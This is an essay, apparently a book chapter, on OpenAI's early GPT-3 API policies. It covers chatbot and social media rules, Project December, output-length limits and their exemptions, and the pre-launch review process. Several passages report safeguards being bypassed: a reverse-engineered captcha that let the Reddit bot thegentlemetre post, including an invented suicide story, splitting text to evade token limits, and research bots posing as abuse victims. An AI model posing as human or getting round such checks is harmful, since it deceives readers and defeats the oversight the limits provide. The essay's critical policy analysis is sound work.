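One developer in the chatbot thread argued that OpenAI was ignoring context by banning the same topics in every setting. The developer said that nobody relies on a game character for medical facts, and that anything violent or upsetting the character says is part of the game and does not spread across social media.

The developer was probably right about false information, but games could still cause distress because GPT-3 could take a story somewhere the player had not chosen. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in spring 2021, recalls this happening in a game that was probably AI Dungeon. In *Moral hazard*, a 2025 opinion piece in DT Next, he writes that players started some of the sexual stories and the AI started others.

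The same developer pointed out that none of the harms on OpenAI's list explained the ban on non-platonic replies. The staff reply had not mentioned romance. The developer, who was outside the company, guessed that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity from "creepy" chatbots. MacFayden, also guessing from outside the company, said of the social media policy that OpenAI did not want to be known as the creator of a "hateful, racist machine".

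Concern for its reputation probably played a part, but OpenAI also had reason to be wary of romantic chatbots because users might become attached to them and because of the trouble with AI Dungeon. These reasons don't show that it needed to ban every romantic reply, including those an adult had requested. A complete ban was easier to enforce, though, and when OpenAI banned adult content in November 2021, it said its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

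These disagreements escalated over Project December, a website where anyone could talk to an open-ended chatbot or customise their own. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened it in summer 2020 with a borrowed beta credential. He made its main chatbot, Samantha, friendly and curious. On 23 July 2021, according to Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica*, the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about a man who had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Within days of the Chronicle article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It told him to either restrict the project to prevent misuse and add an automated monitoring tool, or shut it down. Rohrer refused. He argued that his users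 were "consenting adults" having the most private conversation possible, and that the idea that these chatbots were dangerous was laughable. On 1 September, according to Gadgets 360 (2021), he tweeted that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence". Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before he closed it altogether.

Rohrer's consent argument applies better to some harms than to others. An adult who asks for a sexual chatbot knows roughly what to expect, but someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort has not agreed to be encouraged to self-harm. His privacy argument is weaker because every conversation already passed through OpenAI's servers. On 11 September he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing the accounts that had used it.

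OpenAI could withdraw GPT-3 from a chatbot it objected to. Shevlane contrasts this control with Microsoft's release of the chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft's researchers had found that DialoGPT's outputs were often "unethical, biased or offensive". They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but people could find substitutes online. However, Project December had been open to the public for about a year by the time OpenAI acted against it.

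### Posting, drafting and sharing

OpenAI had different rules for bots that posted on social media automatically, tools that drafted posts for a person, and people who shared text they had generated with GPT-3. The rules were least strict for the last group, who could generally share the text if they labelled it clearly.

Automatic bots had the least chance of approval. In the forum thread *Query regarding a product*, a developer who wanted to build a Twitter bot had learned that OpenAI had shut down some older projects, though another bot, GPT-3 Naval, was still running. Someone replied that OpenAI probably wouldn't allow a new Twitter bot and suggested asking its support staff. It isn't clear whether GPT-3 Naval had permission or whether a person chose its posts. OpenAI later required people to check every output by hand before sharing it, which ruled out fully automatic bots.

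AI21, a rival company that sold access to its own language models, had a more explicit rule. Its *Usage Guidelines* prohibited developers from automatically posting text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Developers could build a bot for a seven-person channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, but they could build a Twitter bot only if a human checked each tweet before it went out.

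OpenAI's position on drafting tools is less clear. According to its change log, OpenAI "clarified" on 26 February 2021 that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators, which suggests that it was already refusing them. In September 2021, a developer in the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* still understood that the API could not be used to generate posts ready to copy and paste, and asked about a tool like Grammarly, which suggests changes as people type. A reply suggested that this would be acceptable because users had to supply the raw material themselves.

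Yet in January 2022 Shevlane listed social media posts among the uses that OpenAI assessed case by case. OpenAI may have refused tools that turned a topic into a finished tweet while considering other kinds of help with social media. Or it may have relaxed the rule on 15 November 2021, when it revised its list of disallowed uses. The change log is too brief to show which explanation is correct.

By 2022, OpenAI did not have a blanket ban on social media products. A version of its *Sharing & Publication Policy* from that year required developers of any application "related to social media" to get approval through App Review "before commencing", which would have made little sense if OpenAI had intended to refuse them all.

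### Cheap text from many accounts

OpenAI wrote that its social media policy was meant to reduce the "possible risks" of combining AI-generated text with social media. MacFayden noticed that OpenAI did not define those risks. But OpenAI had prohibited spam and astroturfing since the API's early days, and GPT-3 could make both much cheaper to produce.

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Before GPT-3, someone who wanted to fake public support for a product or a candidate had to either pay people to write comments or risk suspicion by posting the same message many times. GPT-3 could write thousands of differently worded comments. Each might seem harmless on its own, so a content filter that checked them one at a time would miss the deception.

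OpenAI might accept an editing tool but refuse a tweet generator partly because people who have to write a first draft produce posts much more slowly than people who only have to enter a topic. Requiring a person to approve each post also slows posting.

Text that is cheaper to produce is not necessarily more persuasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University later published an essay on whether generative AI gives bad actors new capabilities or only reduces their costs. The essay described some of the fears as overblown. Lower costs probably matter less to a government that already employs writers than to a spammer working alone, but both still need accounts and an audience.

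OpenAI still treats fake public support as a risk, and its current rules on political campaigning prohibit fake comments and other "astroturfed activity". The rules also prohibit using OpenAI's tools to create campaign messages tailored to individuals or particular groups, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent".

### A Reddit bot that used someone else's app

In autumn 2020 someone used GPT-3 to run an automatic Reddit account, thegentlemetre, without needing their own access to the API. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the account posted for more than a week on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reported that it also posted on AskScience. The Next Web put the account's rate at one post a minute, which would have produced more than 10,000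 posts in a week. The press reports mention only hundreds, so the bot probably posted in bursts.

Philip Winston, a writer, noticed that the account posted long replies very quickly and thought they read like GPT-3 output. He raised his suspicion on a Reddit forum about GPT-3. Another user saw a resemblance to Philosopher AI, an app that used GPT-3 to write short essays. One comment, about the fictional monster Cthulhu, contained the label "Phil. AI:". The replies also tended to be six paragraphs long, the app's maximum.

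Murat Ayfer, the developer of Philosopher AI, confirmed that the text came from his app. He told Gizmodo that a user had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to skip the captcha meant to block automated use. Ayfer fixed the problem, and the long replies stopped.

Many of the posts were harmless, such as a story about people living in lift shafts. Another post described the Illuminati secretly controlling governments. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot posted an invented account of wanting to die and of the parents and teachers who had helped. That post had received sincere replies and 157 upvotes by the time The Next Web wrote about it.

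It isn't clear whether OpenAI had formally approved Philosopher AI, but the app was open to the public and had some safeguards. The person behind thegentlemetre got past the captcha meant to keep bots out. The app also limited the length of each answer, but six paragraphs were long enough for a Reddit comment. Reddit users eventually caught the bot. To catch it themselves, OpenAI or Ayfer would have had to notice one person making an unusual number of requests. OpenAI would have received those requests through Ayfer's app, mixed in with those of his other users.

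The episode also casts doubt on one reason for thinking that GPT-3 was hard to misuse. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced the model, said that unreliable bots would need a person to check their output. But thegentlemetre once began a reply about keeping up with the Joneses, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans", and kept posting. An odd reply does little damage to an account on a casual forum. The reports don't suggest that the bot was promoting a cause, so the episode shows that GPT-3 could reach people unnoticed, but not that it could change their minds.

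The account thegentlemetre was fairly easy to catch because of its speed and the stray label. In 2025, 404 Media reported that researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich had run AI bots on a Reddit debate forum without telling its members. The bots posted more than a thousand comments over several months, sometimes posing as, for example, a rape victim or a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

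OpenAI's rules also did not apply to people who used other models. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher trained a chatbot on posts from 4chan, an online forum known for toxic language, and released it there (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI could not cut him off because he did not depend on its API. He then added nine more bots, which made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, accused him of experimenting on people without their consent.

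### Telling people that no human wrote it

OpenAI barred developers from misleading end users into thinking a human was responding, but did not require them to name GPT-3. Someone in the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* praised the company for caring more about ethics than about getting credit. The arrangement also benefited OpenAI, since people who got an offensive answer from a product might not connect it with the company.

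The rule protected end users, who were not always the people reading the text. Whoever ran the Reddit account thegentlemetre was an end user of Philosopher AI and knew that a machine was writing the posts, but the people who replied did not. People reading tweets drafted with a similar tool might not know either, even if its developer was completely open with customers. AI21's rule had a similar gap, because it prohibited misleading "the first human to view" the text but not necessarily anyone who read it later.

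OpenAI's sharing policy protected readers by requiring people to label the outputs they posted or published. But OpenAI wrote the policy for people using the API themselves, and it is unclear whether it also applied to customers of an approved writing app. Many businesses would have been reluctant to label every post that software had helped them write.

By February 2023, OpenAI required chatbots to disclose that they were AI systems, not merely to avoid deception. Products that simulated another person needed that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Chatbots depicting historical public figures were exempt from this rule. A chatbot imitating a dead fiancée would have needed a label, because she could not consent. But the man who used Project December already knew he was talking to a program, so a label would have done little to prevent him from becoming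 attached to it.

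## Limits on text length, and the companies exempt from them

OpenAI's rules for chatbots and social media tools depended largely on its judgement of a product's purpose, but for some other products it set numerical limits on text length. A writing tool could generate about two sentences on a topic the end user chose, and a summariser could accept about a paragraph. These limits probably date from 12 March 2021, when OpenAI added detailed requirements to its guidelines. Within months, developers were complaining that some of the best-known GPT-3 companies far exceeded them.

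### Thirty tokens out, 150 tokens in

OpenAI limited writing tools to 30 tokens. In the thread *Content Completer requirements library*, one developer quoted this limit from OpenAI's rule on "topic-based generation". Another reported the same limit for a "content completer", presumably a tool that continues text the end user has started.

Thirty tokens are about 22 English words, or about 120 characters by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. A gardening tool operating within the limit might produce: "Tomatoes need at least six hours of sun a day. Water them at the base and pick them when they are red."

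Developers could set a maximum number of tokens for each completion, but GPT-3 did not adjust its sentences to fit and stopped when it reached the maximum, even mid-sentence. In the forum thread *How to get instruct series to limit the output length?*, a developer who asked for a short headline and allowed 10 tokens got "Create fresh blogs and content from the convenience of your". Another developer allowed 20 tokens for a description of a bakery, and GPT-3 wrote one full sentence and stopped two words into the next, at "Tom, the".

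Asking the model to be brief helped, but not reliably. One developer in the thread requested exactly 50 words and got 41, then requested 177 and got 89. Others suggested putting examples of the right length in the prompt, or generating new completions until one fitted. Developers paid for every token, including those in completions they discarded.

OpenAI limited how much text summarisers could take as input. The rule quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline* set a maximum of 150 tokens, or about 112 words, and also required the content filter. The maximum was about 7% of the text GPT-3 could handle at a time. Few people need help with a text that short. The developer who quoted the rule was considering a program that would generate quizzes from whole articles.

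OpenAI did not explain in the quoted rule why it limited the input instead of the summary. It may have worried about open-endedness. An end user allowed a long input could paste in instructions and examples with the text or instead of it, and turn a summariser into a general writing tool.

The limits ruled out some products that propagandists were unlikely to want. In a 2021 discussion on Indie Hackers, a site for people starting small software businesses, one developer described a tool that wrote product descriptions in Polish (*What are you building with GPT-3?*). The developer and a teammate had finished about 80% of it before they read the guidelines closely and found that its output was about four times too long. When they shortened the descriptions to comply, they were left with text that was "very short and useless". They looked for another use for the tool, but disliked depending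 so heavily on OpenAI and largely stopped working on it.

The limit was probably tighter in Polish than in English. GPT-3 learned mostly from English text, and its tokens fit English words best, so the same text generally takes more tokens in another language. A Polish shop would have got fewer than 22 words out of 30 tokens.

### The fear of long articles

OpenAI explained in March 2022 that it had set maximum output lengths because it was worried about long misleading articles, which people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. A 600-word article takes about 800 tokens, so someone using a tool limited to 30 tokens per completion would need about 27 completions to produce one, and would have to keep them all on topic.

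The limits also made products less like the Playground. OpenAI did not give this as a reason in its 2022 explanation, but it fits the company's general wariness of open-ended applications.

Even a limit that worked as intended would not have stopped every propagandist. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report on how propagandists might use such models, notes that restrictions companies impose through an API can reduce the scale of an operation without preventing more tailored uses, such as generating a small number of news articles. Someone who needs only a few articles has time to assemble each one from short pieces or write part of it by hand.

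### Splitting a long text into short pieces

A developer could also keep every GPT-3 request within a limit and still build a product that handled much longer text. The developer in *Confused with the use case guideline* asked whether the 150-token limit applied to everything an end user submitted or only to the input for each request. After another forum member replied, the developer understood that a program might be allowed to summarise a 600-token passage in four requests.

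Such a program would cut the passage of about 450 words into four pieces of about 112 words each, have GPT-3 summarise each piece separately, and join the summaries. The result might be clumsy, because GPT-3 would never process the beginning and end of the passage together. But the end user could summarise four times as much text as the rule seemed to permit. This was the developer's reading of the rule, not a decision by OpenAI, and the developer planned to ask the company about it.

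Splitting the text defeats the limit if OpenAI wanted to restrict how much text people could process. If the aim was to stop end users from giving GPT-3 long instructions, the limit still mostly works, because the model gets no more than 150 tokens from the end user at a time.

In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer pointed out another possible way round the limit. OpenAI had a feature that answered questions from documents developers had uploaded. An end user could submit a long text as a document and then ask a question that amounted to a request for a summary. It was unclear whether the document counted as "user input" and was therefore subject to the 150-token limit.

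Writing tools had a similar weakness. If a tool added each completion to the next prompt, an end user could keep asking it to continue. The rule, as developers quoted it, limited the length of each generation but did not mention how many an end user could request. Limiting the number of requests, which OpenAI also suggested as a safeguard, would have done more to stop someone from producing articles in bulk.

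### Conversion.ai and ShortlyAI

Developers who kept to the 30-token limit had to compete with products that apparently did not. The company they complained about most was Conversion.ai, later renamed Jasper. It launched in January 2021 with a tool for writing Facebook and Google ads, according to Contrary Research, and reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue that year. In *Jarvis by Conversion.ai*, Rogenmoser advertised a "long-form assistant" that could write blog posts, social media posts "and even books".

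In *Content Completer requirements library*, a developer pointed to a video in which Conversion.ai's software generated about a paragraph at a time. The developer estimated this at about 100 tokens, some 70 over the limit. The developer accepted that OpenAI must have checked the company carefully, but asked whether a newcomer with the same safeguards could get the same exception. If not, the developer suggested, OpenAI was helping to create monopolies for the companies that came first.

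Another developer in the thread gave ShortlyAI, a writing assistant, a random idea and got back 147 tokens, or about 110 words. The developer wrote that, with its more advanced commands, ShortlyAI was "basically a copy" of the Playground.

Conversion.ai then bought ShortlyAI, in June 2021 according to The Tech Reviewer. In *Conversion.ai is not following api guidelines for generating text*, a developer posting as jan.buzan.1997 complained that Conversion.ai had gained ShortlyAI's permission to generate long text through the purchase. The developer wrote that the company was now producing more than 150 tokens on any subject and selling "almost complete api access" to anyone who paid for a subscription. Other developers, the post said, did not dare ask for such permission because the guidelines so clearly ruled it out.

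The founder of a health technology start-up also complained that changes to the guidelines had ruled out more than 80% of the start-up's potential uses for GPT-3 "just in the short time since we signed up". The founder recalled that OpenAI had originally expected to relax its rules as it learned more about safety, but wrote that the opposite had happened. The founder predicted that investors would hesitate to pay for a product on such terms, and that some companies would turn to open-source models "completely outside the bounds of any guideline framework".

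The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the founder did not list the uses or say how many there were, and health products faced other restrictions besides length limits. But the complaint about changing rules was reasonable. A start-up could read the guidelines before it began work, as Tingiris advised in his manual, and still find that OpenAI had tightened them before the product was ready.

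Some developers objected, but one who had been through several reviews wrote in the same thread that although the rules seemed very specific at first, learning them had led to better prompts and a better product.

The threads' opening dates are uncertain, but the forum numbered threads in order, which narrows them down. *Content Completer requirements library* must have opened after 12 March 2021, when OpenAI added the requirements it discusses, and before *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?* (2021), which has a post from 21 June. The complaint about Conversion.ai and the question about splitting a 600-token passage both came between that thread and *OpenAI Codex FAQs* (2021), which has a post from 10 August. So the dispute ran through the spring and summer of 2021, while the waitlist was still in place.

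### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI gave three possible explanations in *Content Completer requirements library*. A staff member named Joey wrote that a product might have a "legacy approval", meaning permission that OpenAI had granted under earlier rules and left in place. OpenAI might also be working with "select partners" to help it develop the guidelines. And many applications used other companies' models for some features, and OpenAI's guidelines did not apply to those features. OpenAI's documentation also gave the first two explanations for developers who wanted to know why it allowed another company's product but not theirs.

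Joey did not say which explanation applied to Conversion.ai or ShortlyAI. Conversion.ai launched before March 2021, so it could have had a legacy approval for its original product. That approval would not necessarily have covered a long-form assistant it added later, or everything it did with ShortlyAI after the purchase.

The partnership explanation fits a rumour among developers. In a discussion of ShortlyAI in *What are you building with GPT-3?*, the developer of the Polish tool reported hearing that companies could ask OpenAI for expanded access after using GPT-3 for some time, and give it more detailed usage data in return. OpenAI did run a pilot of long text with a few customers, whom it did not name. Some of the companies that seemed to be breaking the rules may therefore have been taking part in OpenAI's tests.

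Outsiders could not easily tell when a company was using another model. In *Length of outputs*, a thread from after mid-September 2021, a developer asked how Copy.ai, another writing tool, could produce whole sections of blog posts. Someone replied that several less restrictive suppliers existed by then, and that some companies like Copy.ai used them alongside OpenAI. The developer thought this would also explain why Copy.ai had an Instagram caption generator, which OpenAI did not permit. Neither gave evidence of which model Copy.ai used for which feature.

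Rosie, an OpenAI employee who worked on developers' experience of its safety rules, answered jan.buzan.1997. She acknowledged "a disparity in which features different organizations have approval for", called it frustrating, and wrote that OpenAI was working to resolve it and hoped to have news soon. She added that OpenAI did not want people to feel scared to ask for more features, and that it had "some flexibility in things like token limits when other safety mechanisms can be met". She also contacted the start-up's founder privately.

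Developers could therefore negotiate the limits. But the guidelines listed topic-based generation beyond 30 tokens under "Disallowed", and a developer who took that word literally would not have applied. The founder was disappointed to learn from a forum post that the limits were flexible when the documentation was so strict.

Legacy approvals were reasonable for companies that had built a business on OpenAI's earlier permission. A developer in *Content Completer requirements library* agreed that applying new rules to existing approvals would be unfair, but thought that refusing newcomers who met the same security requirements was also unfair. The developer compared this to Apple discovering a privacy risk in the iPhone's camera and then barring only new apps from using it.

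The exemptions also weakened the safety case for the limits. Anyone who wanted long misleading articles could subscribe to an exempt product, so a 30-token limit on other products did little to stop them. OpenAI could have answered that a few exempt companies were easier to monitor than hundreds, or that they had stronger safeguards than most. Either would have been a good answer if true, but OpenAI did not publish the conditions it had set for those companies.

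Another problem was that people could use other models. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* points out that restrictions keep propagandists out only if enough providers impose strong ones, since propagandists can otherwise switch to a model with weaker rules. Restricting the best models may still be worthwhile because it can raise propagandists' costs even when good public models exist. In 2021 GPT-3 was better than any publicly downloadable model, so OpenAI's limits could have raised those costs somewhat, but they also gave its own customers a reason to switch.

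### What the long-form pilot found

OpenAI ran the pilot to find out under what conditions it could safely allow long text. On 3 March 2022, it published its conclusion that output limits had "little effect" on policy violations and that short text promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

This was the only published test of the length limits, and OpenAI described it in a few lines of a footnote. OpenAI did not report how many customers or end users took part, how long the pilot lasted, which rules people broke, or how often they broke them with and without the limits. "Little effect" could therefore mean a small reduction or none that OpenAI could measure.

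There are several possible reasons for the result. Many violations, such as a racist insult or a sexual remark, fit easily into 22 words. People who wanted more text may have got it through repeated requests. OpenAI may also have failed to recognise some of the violations that the limits did affect. A filter is more likely to catch an insult than a long misleading article, which can look like ordinary writing, as Liam Porr's blog posts did.

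If unrecognised violations were common, the pilot is weak evidence about propaganda, which was the reason for the limits. A propagandist was also unlikely to be among the end users of a few companies that OpenAI had chosen to work with. The pilot is better evidence about everyday misuse, and there it suggests that OpenAI had placed a heavy burden on developers of writing tools for little benefit.

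OpenAI's new concern about short text also casts doubt on the limits. Twitter allowed 280 characters in a post, more than twice the length of a typical 30-token completion. A tool could stay within the limit and still write a complete tweet or a comment praising a false story. OpenAI had separate rules against tweet generators and automatic posting, but the length limit did not stop an end user from copying a short completion into a social network by hand.

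OpenAI said it believed short text was more dangerous than longer text, but gave no figures to support this. In the same post, it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which would have helped outsiders judge the claim. It also remained uneasy about writing tools in general. It wrote that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who produce content but be "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole".

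### Simpler rules for writing tools

OpenAI had already changed its rules for writing tools by the time it published the result. At one stage, probably in late 2021, it asked developers of article-writing tools to let end users type only about 50 tokens, and it generally ruled out tools that wrote a paragraph or more. It made an exception for text with a very specific structure, such as a cover letter, a recipe or song lyrics, which would be hard to turn into a general article. A tool could also write the opening paragraph of a blog post if it could not write other kinds of paragraph.

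OpenAI "simplified" its guidelines on copywriting and on writing and editing articles on 19 January 2022, according to its change log. A developer quoted what seems to be the new version in *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*. In it, OpenAI called writing assistance "one of the most powerful uses of GPT-3" and encouraged developers to build tools for copywriting and articles, subject to restrictions. The developer did not quote the restrictions, so it is unclear whether any of the old token limits were among them.

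The developer had noticed that the section on social media still gave "writing a significant portion of a video's script" as an example of a use that OpenAI would not approve, although a script for a YouTube video is much like an article. The developer argued that a video involves more human work, if anything, because someone has to record it. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, confirmed that developers could "absolutely" use the API to help people write scripts as long as a human was in the loop, and thanked the developer for helping to make the guidelines more consistent.

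The change came six weeks before OpenAI published the pilot's result, so the company may well have acted on what it had learned, but the change log includes no reason. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 don't limit the length of text, but they prohibit spam, deceit and political campaigning.

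## The pre-launch review, from form to decision

Developers could read the guidelines to see what OpenAI might accept, but they had to submit a finished or nearly finished product to learn whether they could launch it. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Steve Tingiris prepared his question-answering app, GPT Answers, for this review.

### When a product counted as live

Colleagues and private testers counted towards the limit of five people, so a company needed approval for an internal tool used by six employees or a private test with six customers.

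The rule applied even if nobody saw what GPT-3 wrote. A developer called Cents started a forum thread to ask whether a program that only formatted documents needed approval. Another developer asked about a product that used the API to search text without generating any. Tabarak, answering for OpenAI, said that search needed a review too.

A third developer in the thread wanted to sort public comments by the musician they discussed. GPT-3 would read each comment and return a name. The developer's server would look up the name in its database and tag the comment with the matching musician. Visitors would see only the tag, not GPT-3's output. Tabarak answered that this still counted as going live because a live app was using the output, and recommended submitting it.

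Hidden output can do harm, though usually less than text people read directly. If GPT-3 returned the wrong name for a comment about a musician's arrest, visitors would see the comment attached to an innocent person. The broad rule also meant that developers did not have to judge whether a product was risky enough to need a review.

Developers could apply before they had built everything. In the thread *Pre-launch review command line completion*, a developer was thinking of selling subscriptions to a plug-in that completed commands for programmers, but did not want to build "all of the infrastructure" only to have OpenAI reject the product. Another forum member advised submitting it immediately, since the plug-in already worked well enough to demonstrate. Applying early could save months of wasted work. But logins and usage limits are usually part of a subscription service's infrastructure,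 so OpenAI would have had to judge some of the safeguards from the developer's plans.

### How GPT Answers worked

GPT Answers was a web page with a box for questions. Tingiris built it on OpenAI's Answers endpoint, a part of the API designed to answer questions from documents the developer supplied. Tingiris called these documents the app's "source of truth".

The web page sent each question to the developer's server, which passed it to OpenAI. The Answers endpoint then searched the documents for relevant passages, added them to the prompt and had GPT-3 complete it. For example, a shop could supply a file of its delivery and returns rules. If a customer asked about returning shoes, the endpoint would look for the passage on returns and GPT-3 would write an answer from it.

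On Tingiris's reading, the app fell into the category that OpenAI almost always approved because it kept to those documents. But customers could still type anything into the box, and GPT-3 still wrote the answers, so the documents made a relevant answer likely but not certain.

Before submitting the app, Tingiris worked through several changes based on OpenAI's safety best practices, starting with content filtering. Filtering was fairly easy to add because every answer passed through the developer's server on its way to the customer. The server could check each answer with OpenAI's content filter and hold back anything unsafe. Tingiris expected such changes to make the app harder to exploit and more likely to be approved.

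### What OpenAI asked on the form

Developers applied through a web form called the Pre-Launch Review Request, which OpenAI replaced with a simpler one in March 2022. The older form did not save unfinished answers, and refreshing the page erased them. OpenAI and Tingiris advised developers to draft their answers in another document first.

OpenAI began by asking for a name, the email address the developer used for the API, a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website. The email address would have let staff find the developer's account. A LinkedIn profile might show, for instance, whether someone proposing a tool for accountants had worked in accounting. But none of these answers proved who the applicant was, and developers without a profile or a website could enter "N/A", while those without a company could write "Personal Usage".

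Developers then confirmed that they had read the use-case guidelines and described the product in no more than five lines. They chose its main use from a list and ticked the API features it used. For GPT Answers, a developer could tick the Answers endpoint and explain where the documents came from. Staff could compare the form with the guidelines and see roughly which rules applied. Five lines might fully describe GPT Answers, but no description of a general writing tool could cover everything people would write with it.

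OpenAI also asked developers about their growth plans and gave them a price guide to help them estimate how much of the API they would need. A million tokens cost about $60 with davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and about $6 with curie, a smaller one. For davinci, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens, or about 1.25 million words. That was enough for about 3,300 requests of 500 tokens each, including the hidden instructions.

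Staff could use the estimate to judge whether the developer's plans suited the product. A tool for ten accountants that needed thousands of dollars of text a month would raise questions. The estimate was also useful for business reasons. Tingiris wrote that the approval process helped OpenAI and developers plan for the computing resources an app would need. But OpenAI charged developers for the tokens they used, not the amount it allotted them, so they had little financial reason to request a smaller allotment.

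A product with a low estimated cost could still be unsafe. At davinci's price, generating a 600-word blog post like Liam Porr's would cost about five cents, not counting the prompt or any discarded drafts.

Developers had to send OpenAI a link to a video of the product, no longer than two minutes per feature. OpenAI wanted to see the product respond to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. For example, someone demonstrating GPT Answers for a shop might ask about delivery times and then ask for an insulting joke about a politician. Staff could see whether the app refused, went back to its documents or wrote the joke.

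The video was probably the most useful part of the form, because it let staff watch the product work instead of relying on a description. But the developer chose the inappropriate input and could record the video again if the result was bad. Even an honest developer could miss a serious problem. If an app mishandled one bad input in ten, a developer who tried one at random would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five random bad inputs, the chance would still be about 59%.

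**Input and output lengths.** Developers stated the maximum length of text an end user could enter and GPT-3 could return, with separate figures for each feature if they differed. For input, OpenAI told them to count only what the end user typed, not text the program added itself. Staff could then judge how much room end users had to write their own instructions. A 200-character box, for example, fits a question about shoes but not several pages of text to rewrite.

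Developers also had a financial reason to limit input. *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, a developer's guide that links to the same form, notes that OpenAI charged for the tokens in every request. A user who pasted long documents into a free product could run up a large bill for its developer.

After launch, OpenAI could check the output limit more easily than the input limit. Developers set the maximum output in each API request, so OpenAI could compare that number with the one on the form. The end user's input arrived as part of a longer prompt, so OpenAI would have had to separate it from the developer's text to measure it.

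OpenAI asked applicants for a few sample prompts, especially if they wanted more than the default token limits. Developers could therefore request exceptions on the ordinary form. Staff could use the prompts to see how firmly a product kept GPT-3 to its task, but the developer could rewrite them the day after approval.

**End users and risk controls.** The last safety questions were about who would use the product and how the developer planned to prevent misuse. OpenAI suggested that developers describe any filters and human checks, how they monitored the product and handled personal information, and what data they collected about the safety of its output.

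These answers showed whether a developer had thought about misuse, but staff could not check most of them from the form. For instance, a limit on how often each customer could ask a question would run on the developer's own server. The answers also could not show how people would behave once the product was public, or whether the developer would keep the safeguards in place.

Last, OpenAI asked what had been hardest about building the product and which new features the developer wanted. These questions had little to do with approval and probably helped OpenAI improve the API.

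### How much detail was enough

Developers were unsure how to answer. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, one developer with two or three products in development asked OpenAI to publish some approved requests or make up realistic examples. Another wanted to see rejected requests as well. Rosie, an OpenAI staff member, replied that a high-level summary of the system should be enough and that staff could ask for more.

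A third developer thought some uncertainty was good because each product had its own context, but could not tell how likely a product in a grey area was to pass. Published examples would have helped, especially if OpenAI had explained its reasons. They would also have shown dishonest applicants what a successful answer looked like, although anyone who had read the guidelines could already guess much of it.

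### The decision

OpenAI gave developers an address for its safety specialists and told them to expect a reply, typically within two business days. Staff could approve the product, ask for more information or, "in some cases", turn it down. OpenAI did not send a confirmation email, so developers who missed the confirmation page had no immediate proof that their form had arrived.

Two days was a target, and some developers waited longer. One of them asked in *Haven't received an email regarding the result from the OpenAI app request* whether silence meant rejection. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that it did not, because OpenAI always answered "no matter the result", and advised the developer to check the spam folder and then contact support.

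A refusal could lead to further discussion. Rosie wrote that OpenAI wanted to help people get approved, and that staff tried to give feedback so developers could change their products to meet its safety policies. Developers could also email to clarify their answers. In the thread about the command-line plug-in, one forum member had the impression that OpenAI usually explained why it had rejected an application and how the developer might fix it. Such feedback would have been less useful to a developer whose whole idea broke the rules.

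The approval and refusal rates are unknown because OpenAI did not publish how many products developers had submitted. In March 2021 it reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Many developers on the API were experimenting and may never have asked to launch anything, so dividing the number of applications by the number of developers would not give an approval rate.

Three hundred products in about nine months is roughly one a day. Even if developers submitted several times as many, staff would have had only a handful to review each day, far fewer than the waitlist applications OpenAI must have been processing. They could probably have watched a short video of each product and still met the two-day target. The workload would have been heavier if developers often resubmitted rejected products or asked to add features.

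### Safeguards OpenAI could require

OpenAI wrote in March 2021 that developers had to implement safety measures before launch, "such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human-in-the-loop requirements". The "or" suggests that staff did not require every measure for every product.

A rate limit caps how many requests someone can send in a given time. If GPT Answers allowed 20 questions an hour, an ordinary user would hardly notice, but someone using a program to send thousands would soon have to stop. OpenAI later noted that limits it had intended to curb spam or misleading content also helped developers control their expenses.

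Human review would suit GPT Answers less well than it suits a tool for drafting emails. If an employee had to approve every answer, the shop would lose much of the benefit of automating them.

The guide "What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3" tells developers to make end users log in, limit each person's requests, filter what people type, let them report bad output, and watch for sudden increases in use by particular people or in particular keywords. It also says that charging for a product improved its chances of approval, although developers could offer limited free trials.

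Building all this before launch could be a serious burden for a small team. In "Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?", one developer asked whether a product had to satisfy everything in the questionnaire before launch or could improve gradually afterward. The developer feared spending a long time on safeguards for a product that customers might not want. Rosie replied that the questionnaire itself contained no requirements and was meant to help staff identify risks they "may need to mitigate".

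The guide therefore seems to have overstated what OpenAI required of every applicant. The use-case guidelines contained some fixed conditions, such as the content filter for summarisers, but staff apparently had some freedom to decide which other safeguards a product needed. This spared low-risk products unnecessary work, but developers could not be sure what they would have to build until they had submitted the form.

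### New features needed new approval

OpenAI's approval covered only the product a developer had described. According to the guide, developers needed another review even to add a feature to an approved product. If the developer of GPT Answers added a button that turned answers into marketing emails, staff would have to review it separately. OpenAI advised developers to keep a copy of their form for the next request, since it would not send them one.

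The guide compares the process to Apple's approval of apps for its App Store, except that developers hosted their products on servers of their choice. OpenAI could see requests to its API, but it might not notice if a developer removed a login page or stopped warning people that AI had written the text.

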